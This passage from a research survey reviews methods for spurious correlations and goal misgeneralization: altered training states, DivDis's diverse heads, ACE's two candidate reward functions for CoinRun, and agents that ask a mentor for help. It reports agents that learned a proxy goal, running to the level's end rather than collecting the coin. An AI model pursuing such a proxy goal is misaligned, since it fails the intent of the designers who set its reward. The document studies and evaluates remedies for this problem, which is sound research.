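Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, artificially create exceptions to the spurious correlation. In one of their examples, traffic is heavy by day and light at night, so a driving agent may learn to respond to brightness instead of traffic. Their method replaces one variable in a recorded state, such as brightness, with its value from another record, chosen to differ as much as possible in that variable and as little as possible in the others. A learned model then predicts the reward and next state, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

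They tested the new method on eight driving and robot tasks whose correlations changed at test. Scores were scaled so that an ordinary agent in its training conditions scored 1. After the change, ordinary agents scored between 0.08 and 0.81, while the new method scored between 0.61 and 1.04 and had the highest score on every task. A version of active sampling scored between 0.05 and 0.83, little better than ordinary training on most tasks, as one would expect if the training data contained few exceptions.

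The method assumes that variables can change separately, which is false when one causes the other. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their replacements sometimes break true causal links. Performance held up when they altered between 20% and 70% of the data but collapsed above 80%. They tested the method only on states described by a short list of variables, not on images.

Altered states also do not solve the problem of a perfect proxy by themselves. Suppose the training corridors differ in length but always have the coin at the far end. Copying the coin's position from a short corridor into a long one would put the coin in the middle, separating it from the end. But the reward for reaching it there comes from a model fitted to corridors where the two coincided, and "reward at the coin" and "reward at the end" fit those data equally well. The method penalises unnecessary inputs to the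 model, but each rule needs only one position besides the agent's own, so the penalty does not favour the coin.

### Several hypotheses at once

An algorithm can learn several explanations that fit the training data equally well, then choose between them once more information is available. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with two or more output layers, or heads. Each head must predict the training labels correctly, but the heads must make different predictions on unlabelled examples from the conditions in which the model will be used.

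To make the heads use different features, training penalises the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled examples. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because one head could reverse the other's answers while using the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, their predictions have no mutual information, whereas if both use the animal, their predictions share 1 bit, even if one head always gives the opposite answer.

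A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the algorithm keeps the head with the most correct answers. One picture of a cow on sand could be enough to choose between them. Alternatively, someone can choose without new labels by looking at which part of the image each head relies on, but they need to know which part should matter.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of land birds and water birds, after removing every training image whose background did not match the bird. With 16 labels for choosing between the heads, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8%, and 36.0% when Lee and colleagues chose between them in the same way. The labels therefore helped only because one of the heads had already learned to recognise the birds. With four labels, DivDis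 did better than two methods that used 128 labels for further training.

DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the correlation breaks. If every unlabelled cow also stood on grass, a head that used the animal and a head that used the background would agree on every image, and the penalty on agreement would push the heads away from this pair of solutions. The unlabelled birds came from a set that included the combinations missing from the labelled data.

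DivDis also needs both explanations to fit the training data about equally well. In the earlier variant of Coloured MNIST with a constant colour correlation, a head that uses only shape has an error of 25%, while a head that uses colour can reach 10%, so the requirement to fit the training labels penalises the shape head. DivDis is therefore better suited to perfect correlations than to imperfect ones like this, although IRM fails in both cases.

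#### Two reward functions for CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to an agent's goal. Their algorithm, ACE, learns from ordinary levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, recording the images from the first 50 steps of each but receiving no rewards. It compares the two sets and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end.

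A person looks at one typical high-reward image for each candidate and picks the right one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
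| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as solving the challenge without new reward information in the new levels. But the human's choice is also information about the reward, even if only a single bit. The agent turned back for coins that the ordinary agent ignored, but it still missed more than a quarter of them. Without a score for an agent trained on the true reward, we can't tell how many it could have reached. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it arrived at exactly the two relevant candidates.

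The agent that pursued both rewards improved without anyone telling it which was correct. It could do so because the goals are compatible. An agent can collect the coin and then run to the end. A classifier that is unsure whether to follow shape or colour cannot follow both when they disagree, because it has to give one label. Armstrong and colleagues expect that the agent will eventually choose between rewards itself. It would then need some assumption about which one a designer is more likely to have meant.

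### Asking for help

An agent with two candidate goals could ask for help whenever the goals call for different actions. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested simpler triggers that use only one agent. They trained an ordinary CoinRun agent with the coin at the end of each level, and an expert with the coin in random places. When the ordinary agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

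In one set of experiments, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do, according to any of five measures of its action probabilities. This improved its results, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, which is where the levels differed from training.

Trinh and colleagues then used a detector for unusual observations, applied either to the raw image or to the agent's internal features. The version with internal features did better than the measures of uncertainty. But an agent that asked the expert for help at random moments did about as well, and clearly better than the agents that asked when unsure. Random requests probably helped because they brought in the expert earlier in the level.

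The researchers trained two triggers on the test levels themselves to find out how much better a trigger could be. Both did far better than random requests. The trigger given the raw image made requests in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger given the agent's internal features made requests more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), and mainly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's features contain little or no information about the coin.

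Training gave the agent no reason to represent the coin's position, and if its features leave that out, no trigger based on them can respond to a misplaced coin. The agent would also have to learn new features before it could compare "get the coin" with "go right". ACE and DivDis avoid this problem by learning from data on which the two explanations make different predictions.

The expert's actions supply the information that the training levels lack, but only if the agent asks for help at the right time. The agent also continues to need the expert after training, because in these experiments it did not learn from the help it received.

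### Better objectives or more information

The results support two views of the problem. One is that the standard objectives are at fault and better ones would find the intended feature. The other is that the feature can be found only with new data or explicit assumptions. The table applies the indistinguishability argument to each remedy, for cases where the spurious feature can perfectly substitute for the intended one throughout training.

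| Remedy | What it adds | Can it identify the intended feature? |
|---|---|---|
| ZIN | A recorded variable | No, because the relation never varies |
| Counterfactual supervision | Labels on altered inputs | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Nothing, or edited levels with correct rewards | Only if edits create distinguishing levels |
| Active sampling | Nothing | No |
| Altered states | New combinations with predicted rewards | Only if the predictions happen to be right |
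| DivDis and ACE | Unlabelled data from new conditions and human answers | Yes |
| Asking for help | An expert's actions in new situations | The expert can, but the agent may not ask in time |

For a perfect substitute, the second view is correct as a matter of mathematics, regardless of the experimental results. Every "yes" in the table depends on an answer from someone who knows what the label or goal should be. An objective can also favour one explanation without such an answer, as the information bottleneck favours simpler features, but this assumes that the favoured explanation is the right one. EIIL fell from 67.2% to 17.8% when its assumption was false.

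The first view is stronger when the training data contain a few exceptions. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how training selected its levels, fewer distinguishing levels were enough in most of their tests. The objective also affects how many labels a person has to provide, as the comparison between four labels and 128 on the bird photographs shows. In these cases the information is already available or easy to get, but ordinary training uses it poorly.

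The remedies also differ in how much someone has to suspect beforehand. Choosing a variable for ZIN, or choosing edits that will move the cheese, requires some idea of what might be wrong. DivDis and ACE require less, because the new data show where the explanations disagree, but someone has to collect those data before relying on the model. Neither method helps in time if the correlation first breaks after deployment.
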